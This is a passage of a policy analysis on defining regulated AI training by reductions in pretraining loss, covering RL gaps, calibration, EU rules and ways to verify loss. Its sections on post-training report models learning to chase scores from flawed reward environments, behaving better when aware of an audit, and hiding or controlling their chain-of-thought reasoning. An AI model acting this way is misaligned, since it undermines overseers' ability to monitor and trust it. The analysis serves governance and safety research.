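where a, b and c are constants and the loss belongs to the base model. The constant c gives the expected difference in score between two models with the same loss, one released a year after the other. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, and dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives the 52%. Loss and date together account for 90% of the variation in the scores.

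The release date stands in for everything apart from loss that changed over those 18 months. That includes RL, longer reasoning and training on the output of stronger models, so the 6.9 points do not measure RL alone. The sample leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on Ivanov's machine. Simple changes to the method made little difference to the estimate. Restricting the sample to one company's models could move it much more, though 52% always remained within the error range.

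Kaplan's figures imply a much faster rate. OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 in eleven months, a gain of about 24 points a year with almost no change in loss. From Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, over eight months, the gain was about 16 points a year. Most of the difference probably comes from the switch to reasoning models, which could happen only once. Ivanov's models were all reasoning models already, so 6.9 points may be closer to the ordinary pace. But a cap on loss might lead companies to look for another change of that kind.

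Epoch AI's public figures offer a rough check. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, and links the change to reasoning models and a stronger focus on RL. OpenAI's loss barely moved that year. But the faster rise began five months before the first reasoning models appeared, so either they are only part of the explanation or the date is imprecise.

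All these rates assume that a point on the index means the same at every level. The index's intervals depend on the statistical model used to build it, much as they do for IQ, and nobody can show that the step from 130 to 140 is as large as the step from 170 to 180. This matters more for a figure such as 52% than for the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, where the size of the gap does not change the conclusion.

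### Longer reasoning at run time

Some gains involve no training. A reasoning model usually does better on a hard problem if its user lets it write 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 500, and its weights are the same in both cases. The clause covers only processes that change the weights, so it does not apply here, and neither does MIRI's definition of a training run.

The loss test cannot detect this ability because the model must assign a probability to the next token without writing anything down first, even when that token is the result of a long sum. This is why, as Pachocki concedes, chain-of-thought reasoning raises ability without lowering loss.

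Inspectors could change the test to let the model reason before each prediction. If it wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each of the 660,000 tokens in the sample suggested earlier, a model with a trillion weights would need about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which one A100 could do in roughly seven weeks. That is feasible, but base models have not learned to reason in this way, and a developer's choice of prompt could change the result a great deal. The result would also depend on how much reasoning the inspectors allowed, so the parties would have to agree on that amount too.

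### Ways to close the gap

One repair is to give RL its own version of the loss test. The parties would agree on a set of reference tasks and a grader, and a process would count as training if it raised the model's average score by more than a set amount. On fixed tasks with a fixed grader, the gains from successive updates add up just as reductions in loss do. The problem is that average score counts a rise from 20% to 70% in arithmetic as 25 times the gain of a rise from 1% to 3% in research mathematics. Statisticians who design exams deal with this problem of scale by using the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Measured by the natural log of the odds, the gains are 2.23 in arithmetic and 1.12 in research mathematics, a ratio of 2.

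The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same idea, which statisticians call item response theory, to estimate the difficulty of each test along with the ability of each model. A drafter who fixes the tasks, the grader and the scale has therefore built a benchmark index. Models would eventually outgrow it, which is the weakness that made Pachocki prefer loss. The inspectors would have to keep adding harder tasks and keep them secret.

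Another fix is to count the computation spent on RL and regulate it above a threshold, as MIRI's draft does with its limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. A developer can calculate this amount in advance, but the parties must agree on what to include. If a model with a trillion weights writes 10 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, the writing takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If the developer trains on only a quarter of the attempts, the updates take another 1.5 × 10²³. A rule that counted only the updates would miss more than half of the computation. Chips also do much the same work when writing attempts as when answering customers, so an inspector watching a data centre could easily mistake one for the other.

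The EU's threshold refers to the cumulative computation used for training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that this phrase covers the source of a reasoning model's ability unless regulators interpret it quite broadly. The recital that mentions synthetic data and fine-tuning supports a broader reading, but it does not mention RL. Caputo also expected pretraining to stall, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's results in 2026 contradict, but the argument that rules tied to pretraining miss gains made elsewhere does not depend on that forecast. Caputo recommends that regulators also monitor data, the computation used to run models, and new algorithms.

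A FLOP count for RL would also become less useful as methods improve, for the same reason that other FLOP thresholds do. Kaplan thinks that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. 机器之心 also reports his caveat that computation remains perhaps the most important resource, since companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

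The bluntest fix is to treat all RL as regulated training. This would cover a student teaching a small network to play a computer game and a firm tuning a downloaded model to write shorter emails. It would also be easy to avoid, because RL is hard to separate from ordinary fine-tuning. When the grader gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, the surrogate loss is just the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the successful attempts, multiplied by the success rate. A company could therefore save the successful attempts and have another team "fine-tune" the model on them, and the first update would push the weights in the same direction as RL. To prevent this, the rule would have to depend on where the training text came from. It would then also cover a company that fine-tunes its chatbot on the replies customers liked best.

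Read literally, the illustrative clause already covers some RL. It counts a process "together with earlier such processes", so once a model's loss is more than d below the baseline, any further change to its weights counts as part of a total reduction greater than d. If the baseline were GPT-5.2's loss of 0.888 and d were 0.1, the clause would cover RL on GPT-6 Astra's base model, which has a loss of 0.783. It would not cover RL on GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, which has a loss of 0.828, although OpenAI describes Sol as a cybersecurity expert.

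This reading suggests a better compromise than regulating all RL. Loss would determine which models are strong enough to be covered, and RL on those models would need permission if it used more than a modest amount of computation. The student would be exempt because the small network has a high loss, and a bank that adjusted Astra's tone of voice would be exempt because it used so little computation. The compromise would still leave a large gap, because a developer could apply unlimited RL to an unregulated base model with a loss just above the trigger.

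### Whether a limit on pretraining would push developers towards RL

Kaplan expects companies to use that opening. He argues that if they are barred from lowering their loss further, they will take smaller and cheaper base models and apply very intense RL to them. They might also include ordinary next-token prediction in the RL stage. The clause would cover that added prediction training if inspectors measured loss after every stage, but not if the limit applied only to the finished base model.

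He thinks this route is more dangerous, as well as a way round the limit. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, which are the tasks and graders a model trains on. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, intense training amplifies the bad behaviour and teaches the model to chase scores. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

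Kaplan's measurements come from automated audits of four Claude models that entered post-training at about the same time. A higher score means more misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended.

| Model, from smallest to largest base model | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

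The models built on stronger base models behaved better, and Kaplan says several generations of Claude have shown the same pattern. He calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well because of the audit. Without it, the score still falls from 3.19 to 2.79 across the other three models.

The audits do not test Kaplan's warning directly, though. They compare larger and smaller base models that went through post-training together, whereas the warning concerns a small base model with far more RL than its rivals. A fairer experiment would compare a small model after heavy RL with an equally capable larger model after light RL.

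OpenAI worries about the opposite danger, because models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan accepts the finding and adds to it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. He replies that better pretraining will also improve the models used as monitors, and he thinks capping pretraining while leaving RL free is riskier. Neither company has shown how the two dangers compare.

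Two days before Kaplan's article appeared, three members of the AI Futures Project responded to the general objection that loss limits ignore post-training. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue that this gap makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful, because limiting part of AI progress still slows progress and companies could later extend an existing standard to cover RL. They acknowledge that a weak standard might crowd out a better one, but think the benefit of having any real standard probably outweighs this risk.

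They also see a small advantage in leaving post-training unrestricted. Unused discoveries would accumulate under a limit, as Stein-Perlman objected, and continued progress in RL would make the jump in ability when the limit ends a little smaller.

This reply is persuasive against the claim that a rule that misses RL is useless, but it does not answer Kaplan's argument that a limit would change what companies do and make the resulting models less safe. If he is right about RL, a partial rule could do harm even without crowding out anything. The harm would depend on how much extra RL the rule caused. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to do as much useful RL as they can, so the increase would come mainly from staff and computing power freed from pretraining. The amount freed would depend on the rule's legal consequence. A duty to notify inspectors of pretraining would hardly change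 a laboratory's plans, whereas a ban would free its entire pretraining budget for RL.

Larsen and colleagues doubt that a limit on loss could work for long. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build even more capable systems without breaching the limit. They conclude that the rules will eventually have to restrict more than loss if a slowdown is to last.

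## Updates that lower loss without adding risk

A loss test can also make the opposite error and count an update as training although it gives the model no new dangerous ability. The clearest case is an update that changes only how confident the model is.

### Correcting a model's confidence

A language model is well calibrated if the tokens it gives an 80% probability come next 80% of the time, just as it rains on 80% of the days when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain.

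Suppose a model always divides its probability between two tokens, with 99% for its first choice and 1% for the other, but the first choice is right only 80% of the time. Its loss is

−(0.8 × ln 0.99 + 0.2 × ln 0.01) = 0.93.

The developer then rescales the probabilities to 80% and 20%, and the loss becomes

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50.

The model's first choice never changes, so anyone who always takes it gets exactly the same text as before. Yet the loss has fallen by 0.43, more than four times the illustrative d. OpenAI's whole published gain from GPT-3.5 to its internal model of November 2026 was 0.254.

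The usual method is temperature scaling. The last step of a language model gives every token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a constant T before they become probabilities, and a T above 1 makes the model less confident. In the example, T is ln 99 / ln 4, or about 3.3. Dividing every score by the same constant leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged, as *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out. Developers usually choose T by minimising the negative log-likelihood on a separate set of text, according to *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024). Negative log-likelihood is the loss that the clause measures, so the developer lowers that loss directly by adjusting a single number.

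A developer can divide the scores by T each time the model runs, or divide the weights of the last layer by T once. The outputs are identical, but only the change to the weights counts as training under the clause.

The rescaled model may even be less useful. A chatbot that picks tokens according to these probabilities is right 79% of the time before rescaling and 68% after. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* tested base models at temperatures from 0.5 to 5. For most of the models, the share of valid outputs held steady up to 1.5 and collapsed above it.

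How much loss a developer could remove this way depends on how overconfident the model is. If the model gives its first choice a probability p and is right with frequency a, the excess loss is

a × ln(a/p) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

For a model that is right 80% of the time, the formula gives these values:

| Probability given to the first choice | Loss that rescaling removes |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.009 |
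| 0.90 | 0.044 |
| 0.95 | 0.140 |
| 0.99 | 0.429 |

Only severe overconfidence would take an update past d. Base models are seldom severely overconfident, because pretraining penalises overconfidence at every step, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes them as fairly well calibrated. Post-training makes them overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average, but it also raised the calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that instruction tuning also raises the loss itself, and by more in larger models.

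Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, trained a small add-on that predicts a separate temperature for each token, and improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods. A firm that downloads a chat model and corrects its confidence this way could noticeably lower the model's loss without teaching it anything.

Inspectors can remove most of this effect by fitting the best temperature for each model, old and new, on separate text before comparing their losses. Both models in the example would then have a loss of 0.50. But fitting a temperature can't remove the effect of every such repair. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite loss on ordinary text however capable it is. An update that restored the letter would lower the loss by an infinite amount, whatever temperatures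 the inspectors fitted.

### Four routine updates

Most harmless updates teach the model something. The table below lists four common ones, with d set to 0.1 and each reduction in loss measured from the parent model. The changes in loss are assumptions, since an update's effect on average loss depends mainly on how much of the reference text it concerns.

| Update | Assumed effect | Fall in average loss |
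|---|---|---|
| Adding a less-used language, 5% of the reference text | Loss on that language falls from 2.4 to 1.2 | 0.06 |
| Refreshing knowledge to a later date, with 10% of the text about recent matters | Loss on that tenth falls by 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Adapting to one company's code, with that code as the reference text | Probability of one token in ten rises from 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Repairing a compressed model | Loss on all text falls from 0.93 to 0.81 | 0.12 |

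Adding one new language stays below the threshold, but adding two would take the total to 0.12 and exceed it. This would be more likely if governments insisted on having their own languages in the reference set, because each language would carry more weight. The update mostly lets more people use abilities that the model already had in English. It adds some risk, since fraudsters could write convincing messages in the new language and the model's safety training may carry over to it poorly. But it brings the model no closer to designing a weapon or automating AI research.

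A knowledge refresh lowers the loss only if the reference set contains text from after the model's old cutoff date. Inspectors who replace the set every year will include such text. Four yearly refreshes would then lower the loss by a total of 0.12 just by keeping the model's knowledge current. The new knowledge could add risk in narrow areas, such as recently published software flaws, but most of it would be names, prices, events and new versions of programming tools.

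If developers measure loss on their own documents, as OpenAI does, training on company code can lower the loss without adding risk, because a codebase is much easier to predict once the model has learned its function names and file layout. The same update would leave the loss on general text flat or raise it. A bank's coding assistant becomes no more dangerous by learning the bank's conventions. An AI laboratory's assistant is a harder case, because a model that knows the laboratory's training code could speed up the laboratory's research.

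Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, either by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantisation) or by deleting the less important weights (pruning). Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, expect both techniques to make a model worse in most cases. Some developers then train the compressed model briefly to recover the lost performance. If the original had a loss of 0.80, the repaired model at 0.81 can do nothing that the original couldn't, though more people can afford to run it. The clause would cover this repair only if it measured the reduction from the compressed model's loss. Measuring from the lowest loss of any of the model's ancestors would exclude the repair. It would also exclude the recalibration of a chat model's confidence, provided that inspectors can measure the loss of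 its base model.

Setting the baseline at a named existing model would spare most companies these problems. Frontier developers would still face them, because the clause covers every further change to a model past the trigger, even a change to its tone.

The converse also holds, as small fine-tuning runs can weaken a model's safety behaviour with almost no change in loss.

### Whether lower loss means more ability

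These cases matter more because, in pretraining, a fall in loss is a fairly good sign of greater ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that models trained on the same mix of data to the same loss have similar abilities across a wide range of tasks, even when their size, amount of training and network design differ. The relation between loss and ability is not always smooth, and on some tasks a lower loss goes with a worse score. A different mix of data also gives a different relation.

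*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for several ways of stretching a limited supply of training text. Runs of every size and method fell on one curve of benchmark score against loss. On the harder tests, such as school mathematics and programming, small models score close to chance, so the score was the model's loss on the correct answer. Accuracy on five easier tests followed the same pattern, which is stronger evidence because it is not surprising that one kind of loss predicts another.

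Some abilities appear only below a particular loss. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models do no better than guessing until their pretraining loss drops below a threshold, whatever the size of the model. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists four benchmarks with this pattern, which consist of exam questions and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. If the loss of a model with N weights is

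L(N) = L∞ + (N/N₀)^(−α),

where L∞ is the floor and N₀ and α are constants, the loss reaches a threshold η when

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

A smooth fall in loss can therefore produce an ability that seems to appear suddenly as models grow. With α at 0.35, halving the distance between the threshold and the floor means a model must be about seven times as large to gain the ability.

This supports monitoring loss, but researchers can find the threshold for a dangerous ability only after someone has built a model that has it.

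Scores on particular tests are much harder to predict than loss. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain why for multiple-choice tests. They checked how closely the results on each question followed the computation used in training, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On one science test, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when they scored a model by the log of the probability it gave to the right answer. The share fell to 40% when they counted only the probability on the answers offered and rescaled it to add up to 100%, and it fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

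A model's multiple-choice score is hard to predict from its loss on the right answers because the score also depends on the probability of every wrong option. Suppose a small model gives 2% to the right answer and 1% to the most tempting wrong one, with the rest on words that are not among the options. A larger model gives them 6% and 8%. Its loss on the right answer is 1.1 nats lower, but it now picks the wrong option. Averages over many benchmarks are easier to predict, which fits Ivanov's success in predicting a broad index from loss and release date.

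Some training choices raise both a model's loss and its eventual ability. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied the strength of weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. Models with a billion weights reached losses of 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706 at the weakest, middle and strongest of three settings. The lowest and highest losses differ by 0.098, almost exactly d, yet the two models with the higher losses did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

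*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) enlarged a model's vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens, which lowered the loss by about 0.07 and raised average benchmark accuracy. Much of the gain came from predicting common words better, and these words appear often in benchmark questions. A regulator could correctly infer from the lower loss that the model had improved, but would learn little about whether it had become more dangerous.

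A genuine fall in pretraining loss may add risk even when scores stay flat, by making models harder to monitor, as OpenAI found. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this, but it compares base models with one another. It gives no reason to think that a rescaled temperature or a new language would have the same effect.

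The studies that find a dependable link between loss and ability all vary the amount of pretraining while keeping the training data roughly constant. A language update or a knowledge refresh changes the data, and correcting the model's confidence adds almost no data. So the link is weakest for the updates that a loss test is most likely to catch by mistake.

### How EU law treats a modified model

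The EU's AI Act puts obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models, and thousands of companies adapt models that others provide. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when such a company becomes a provider itself. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission uses computation as an indicator of such a change, so a company counts as a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

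The European Commission confirms the one-third threshold in its *General FAQ* and expects most fine-tuning to fall below it. A company above the threshold has to document only its modification and the new training data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. According to the law firm Freshfields, if a modifier doesn't know how much computation went into the original model and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others.

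This test exempts harmless updates, but it also exempts many other modifications. A company could use almost 10²⁵ FLOP to modify a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train without becoming a provider under the test. Training a new model with that much computation would bring it almost to the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

The Act also regulates AI systems by use, so a new use can matter even if the weights don't change, and a test based on loss would not detect it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, gives the example of a system designed for a low-risk purpose that somebody starts to use in a high-risk area.

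The nearest official relative of a measured-change test is the study by Pacchiardi and colleagues, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre published. It is an external study and does not state the Commission's position. The study asks when a modified model behaves differently enough to count as a new one, and proposes measuring the difference directly. Evaluators would rate the original and the modified model in four cognitive domains and add up the differences:

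distance = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|.

If the original model's levels are 3.0, 2.5, 4.0 and 3.5 and the modified model's are 3.4, 2.5, 3.8 and 3.6, the distance is 0.4 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to other measures because it adds up over successive modifications, as loss does, provided that the modifications keep moving each ability in the same direction. If one update raises a level by 0.4 and the next lowers it by 0.4, the separate distances add up to 0.8, but the model is back where it started. The distance also counts declines, so a badly compressed model could qualify as new. A treaty meant to limit danger would count only the rises, which total 0.5 in the first example.

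The study's other measure is how often two models agree on individual questions, calculated from the probabilities they give to each option and corrected for the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

For the overconfident model, the result depends heavily on the choice of measure. Rescaling doesn't change any of the model's first choices, so its ability levels stay the same and the distance is correctly zero. But the agreement score between the model and its rescaled copy is only about 0.48 on questions with two options, because the score uses probabilities. A simpler version that uses only the option each model picks gives 1.

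Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend measuring the distance between ability levels, which reflects broad changes and depends less on the choice of benchmark. They set no threshold, calling that a policy decision. Their method would handle the language update and the compression repair better than loss does, but it would require much more testing. They acknowledge that it can miss changes in risk that arise when a model's inclinations change but its abilities stay the same.

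They also consider substitutes that are easier to measure, such as the computation, money or data used in a modification. They found no ready way to predict changes in behaviour from these, since some fine-tuning methods achieve far more than others with the same computation. They propose experiments in which researchers would apply one kind of modification at varying strengths to several models, measure how far the models' abilities changed, and set a threshold for the substitute only if it predicted the change. A treaty body could test loss in the same way, by applying routine updates to open-weight models and recording the fall in loss and the change in ability.

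### Exempting updates by size, purpose or subject

A treaty could keep a loss-based definition and exempt harmless updates from it. The easiest exemption to check is one based on computation. The table gives rough amounts for a model with a trillion weights, at 6 FLOP per weight and token. (Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and would need less.)

| Update | Assumed training text | FLOP |
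|---|---|---|
| One company's code | 100 million tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Repair after compression | 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10²¹ |
| A new language | 10 billion tokens | 6 × 10²² |
| A year's new text | 100 billion tokens | 6 × 10²³ |

An exemption below 10²² FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty starts requiring approval, would cover the company's code and the compression repair but not the new language. The knowledge refresh would take six times as much computation as the draft allows for any post-training. Raising the exemption to cover the refresh would also exempt a lot of reinforcement learning. An exemption by size also needs a running total, for the same reason the clause does.

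An exemption could depend on the developer's purpose. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose exemptions of this kind for a related scheme that would limit the share of computation AI companies spend on making models more capable. They would exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development, and treat work that uses little computation as negligible. Their definition has to hold up even if companies redescribe their work to escape it, and they suggest dropping the exemptions if they prove too hard to judge.

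A company could easily describe an attempt to build a better model as a refresh. A year's new text contains a great deal of new code, scientific writing and output from stronger models, and training on 100 billion tokens of it is ordinary pretraining, whatever the company calls it. Inspectors would have to examine the data and the company's records to tell the two apart.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe such records for the limit on computation. Companies would log the chip-hours, model and data for each job, and classify the job as capabilities work or other work. They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown if companies try to cheat, but think that extra auditing could keep the error at about 6%. That may be good enough for a company-wide budget, where one misclassified job hardly changes the total, but it is less reassuring when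 a single misclassified job could be the training run the treaty is meant to prevent.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems suggest another way to handle purpose. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned it and included it in the original assessment. A developer could likewise get approval in advance for a year of language updates and refreshes. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet guarantee how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, so inspectors would still have to test the result.

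An exemption by subject can rest on measurement rather than on anyone's intentions. The developer declares which part of the reference text the update concerns, and the inspectors check how far the loss fell on everything else. If a new language accounts for the whole 0.06 drop in loss, the loss on the other 95% of the text has not changed and the update is exempt. If a supposed refresh also lowers the loss on old mathematics and old code, it has improved the model in general and counts in full. Inspectors can run this test with the measurements the clause already requires.

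For most developers, the list of permissible subjects could reasonably include languages, recent events and a company's own paperwork. Medicine is riskier, though it looks just as harmless and would be popular with governments, because a model that becomes much better at predicting medical papers also becomes better at predicting virology papers. Drafters could exempt medicine only if the reference set had a separate virology portion on which the loss must not fall.

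## Who can compute the loss, and how it could be distorted

Every use of a loss-based definition requires measuring a model's loss. Anyone who has the model can do this easily, but developers guard their models closely, and a developer whose work the rule restricts has a reason to make the loss look higher than it is.

### What the calculation needs

An inspector needs the base model, its tokenizer and the reference text. Running the model over the text once gives the probabilities at every position, because each prediction is based on the true preceding text, not the model's own output. The inspector calculates the loss per byte from these probabilities, then repeats this on the same text with the model from before the update, or with whatever baseline the rule specifies.

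Scoring 660,000 tokens with a trillion-weight model takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one A100 could perform in about 70 minutes. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary portable disk. A rule could therefore require developers to keep a copy of every base model at little cost, but a thief could easily carry such a disk out of the building.

The inspector must have the probability of every token in the text, including those to which the model gave a low probability. Suppose the model gave 2% of the tokens an average probability of about one in 8,000. Each of those tokens adds about 9 nats to the total loss, so together they add 0.18 to the average loss, nearly twice the illustrative d of 0.1.

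### What each level of access proves

| Access | What an inspector can establish | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Figures the developer publishes | The trend the developer reports | That the figures are right and cover every model |
| An interface that returns probabilities | The loss of whatever model answers | That the base model is answering |
| A supervised run on the developer's machines | The loss of the model loaded that day | That the developer trained or uses this model |
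| The weights | The loss on any text, as often as necessary, and after further training | That no better model exists |

Cotra, Denain and their colleague Cunningham used published figures to fit a trend to OpenAI's released models, but nobody outside the company can recompute the figures, because the test text is OpenAI's private code. Only OpenAI can say whether they correct for the change of tokenizer. Pachocki writes that the decision to publish took some thought, since the figures let competitors see where the company stands.

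A developer that publishes results also chooses which models to include. Anthropic's chart showed three unreleased models, though the company was not required to disclose them. The strongest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 179.4 for its best public model, according to 机器之心.

Commercial interfaces are a poor substitute for direct access to the base model. They usually serve the post-trained version, whose loss on ordinary text tends to be higher. Many return no probabilities, and others give them only for the 20 or so most likely tokens at each position. An inspector can tell only that a token outside that list was less likely than the last one shown, and the least likely tokens add the most to the loss. The company running the interface also sees the test text as it arrives, and could route an inspector's requests to a weaker model.

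A supervised run avoids most of these problems if the inspector can examine the software and watch the model load. Holding the weights is better still, because the inspector can then repeat the measurement, fit a temperature to correct the model's confidence, and train a copy to see whether the developer has hidden some of the model's abilities.

### Two secrets

A developer will not hand over the model's weights, because anyone with a copy has the product. The inspector will also keep the reference text secret, because a developer who knows it can train the model to do badly on it.

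A simple procedure keeps the developer from adapting the model to the reference text before a measurement. The developer first calculates a hash of the weights, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single weight and from which nobody can reconstruct the weights. The inspector records the hash and then reveals the text. If the developer altered the model after seeing the text, its hash would no longer match. Once revealed, the text can't be used for secret testing again, so every measurement needs new text. At 20 cents a word, half a million words of commissioned writing would cost $100,000, a small sum compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

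The weights are harder to protect. Four arrangements are available, and they differ a good deal in how soon anyone could use them.

**Embedded evaluators** are outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to host evaluators from several organisations, with access to systems and data comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key figures. OpenAI has made a similar commitment, 机器之心 reports. The weights stay inside the company, and the cost is mainly salaries and security vetting. This arrangement is the closest to being ready, but it depends on the host's cooperation. It also suits companies under one government much better than rival states, because an American laboratory would be unlikely to give a Chinese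 official the same access as its own staff.

**A neutral facility** would be a room of machines that both sides have inspected, with no connection to the outside. The developer brings the weights, the inspector brings the text, and both watch the operators erase everything afterwards. Thirty-two H100 chips have enough memory for a trillion weights and would have cost about $1 million in 2025. Guarding the room and moving the weights safely would probably cost more than the chips. The parties could avoid moving the weights by putting a sealed machine in the developer's data centre, but they would then have to trust that nobody had tampered with it between visits.

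**A trusted execution environment** serves the same purpose as the sealed room, using a protected part of a chip that even the chip's owner cannot look into. Both sides approve the measuring program in advance. The chip then loads the program and signs a statement of what it has loaded, using a private key that the manufacturer built in. After both sides have checked the statement, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the inspector sends the encrypted text. The chip decrypts them inside the protected area and releases only the loss. A loss given to three decimals carries about ten bits of information, whereas the weights hold some 16 trillion, so the result reveals almost nothing about the weights.

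This would be the neatest solution if the hardware were good enough. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart on verifying AI agreements names Nvidia's Confidential Computing as an existing version and says minimal forms of secure evaluation should be available soon. It also says current AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. An attacker who extracted a chip's private key could sign false statements without the other side noticing. A company would rarely go to that trouble to avoid a notification duty, but a government breaking a treaty might.

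**A cryptographic proof** requires no trust in the chip. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, runs the model on the text, and produces a mathematical proof that the weights behind that hash give the stated loss. Anyone can check the proof quickly without learning the weights. With current methods, producing the proof would take roughly 100,000 times the arithmetic of the measurement itself, equivalent to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about a day and a half on a thousand H100s at full speed. That is feasible in principle, but nobody routinely proves computations on models of this size. The developer also has to see the text to run the model on it, so the inspector would still use up a fresh set every time.

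For a rule within one country, evaluators could start computing the loss now, using each text only once. Between rival countries, a sealed machine that both have inspected looks more dependable than current chip security or cryptography.

### Whether the tested model is the trained one

All four arrangements establish the loss of whichever model the developer provides, so a developer could provide a weaker one, such as a copy saved halfway through training. MIRI suggests requiring proof that the code and weights in the secure environment match those used in training or deployment.

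Matching against deployment means comparing hashes with the model serving customers. A company may serve a compressed version of the model, though, and any compression changes the hash. The served model has also been through post-training, so the inspector has to trace it back through every stage to its base model. The strongest models may have no customers. Faisal notes that Kaplan wants auditors inside the laboratories partly to check models that outsiders cannot reach.

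Matching against training means checking that the declared run produces the declared weights. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the data used in between. Inspectors choose some of the intervals at random, repeat the training on hardware they trust, and compare the result with the next saved copy. If a run has 10,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 3% of them, an inspector who repeats 100 has a 95% chance of picking at least one false interval while repeating only 1% of the original computation. The comparison needs a small tolerance, because chips working in parallel add numbers in varying order, which slightly changes the rounding.

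Repeating part of the training proves that the declared model came from the declared run, but not that the developer stopped training there. A company could stop recording, continue training a copy elsewhere, and show inspectors a genuine model that is no longer its best.

### Models that nobody declares

Loss doesn't help inspectors find a hidden model. A data centre gives off heat, draws power and occupies a building, but an outsider can't observe the loss of a model running inside it. To find undeclared models, a loss-based treaty would therefore need the same search for chips as a FLOP-based treaty.

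That search becomes harder as training becomes more efficient. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three problems: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the first two to stay manageable as the computation needed for a violation falls, because a handful of firms make all the advanced chips and inspectors can watch each chip individually. Finding hidden chips eventually fails. Satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

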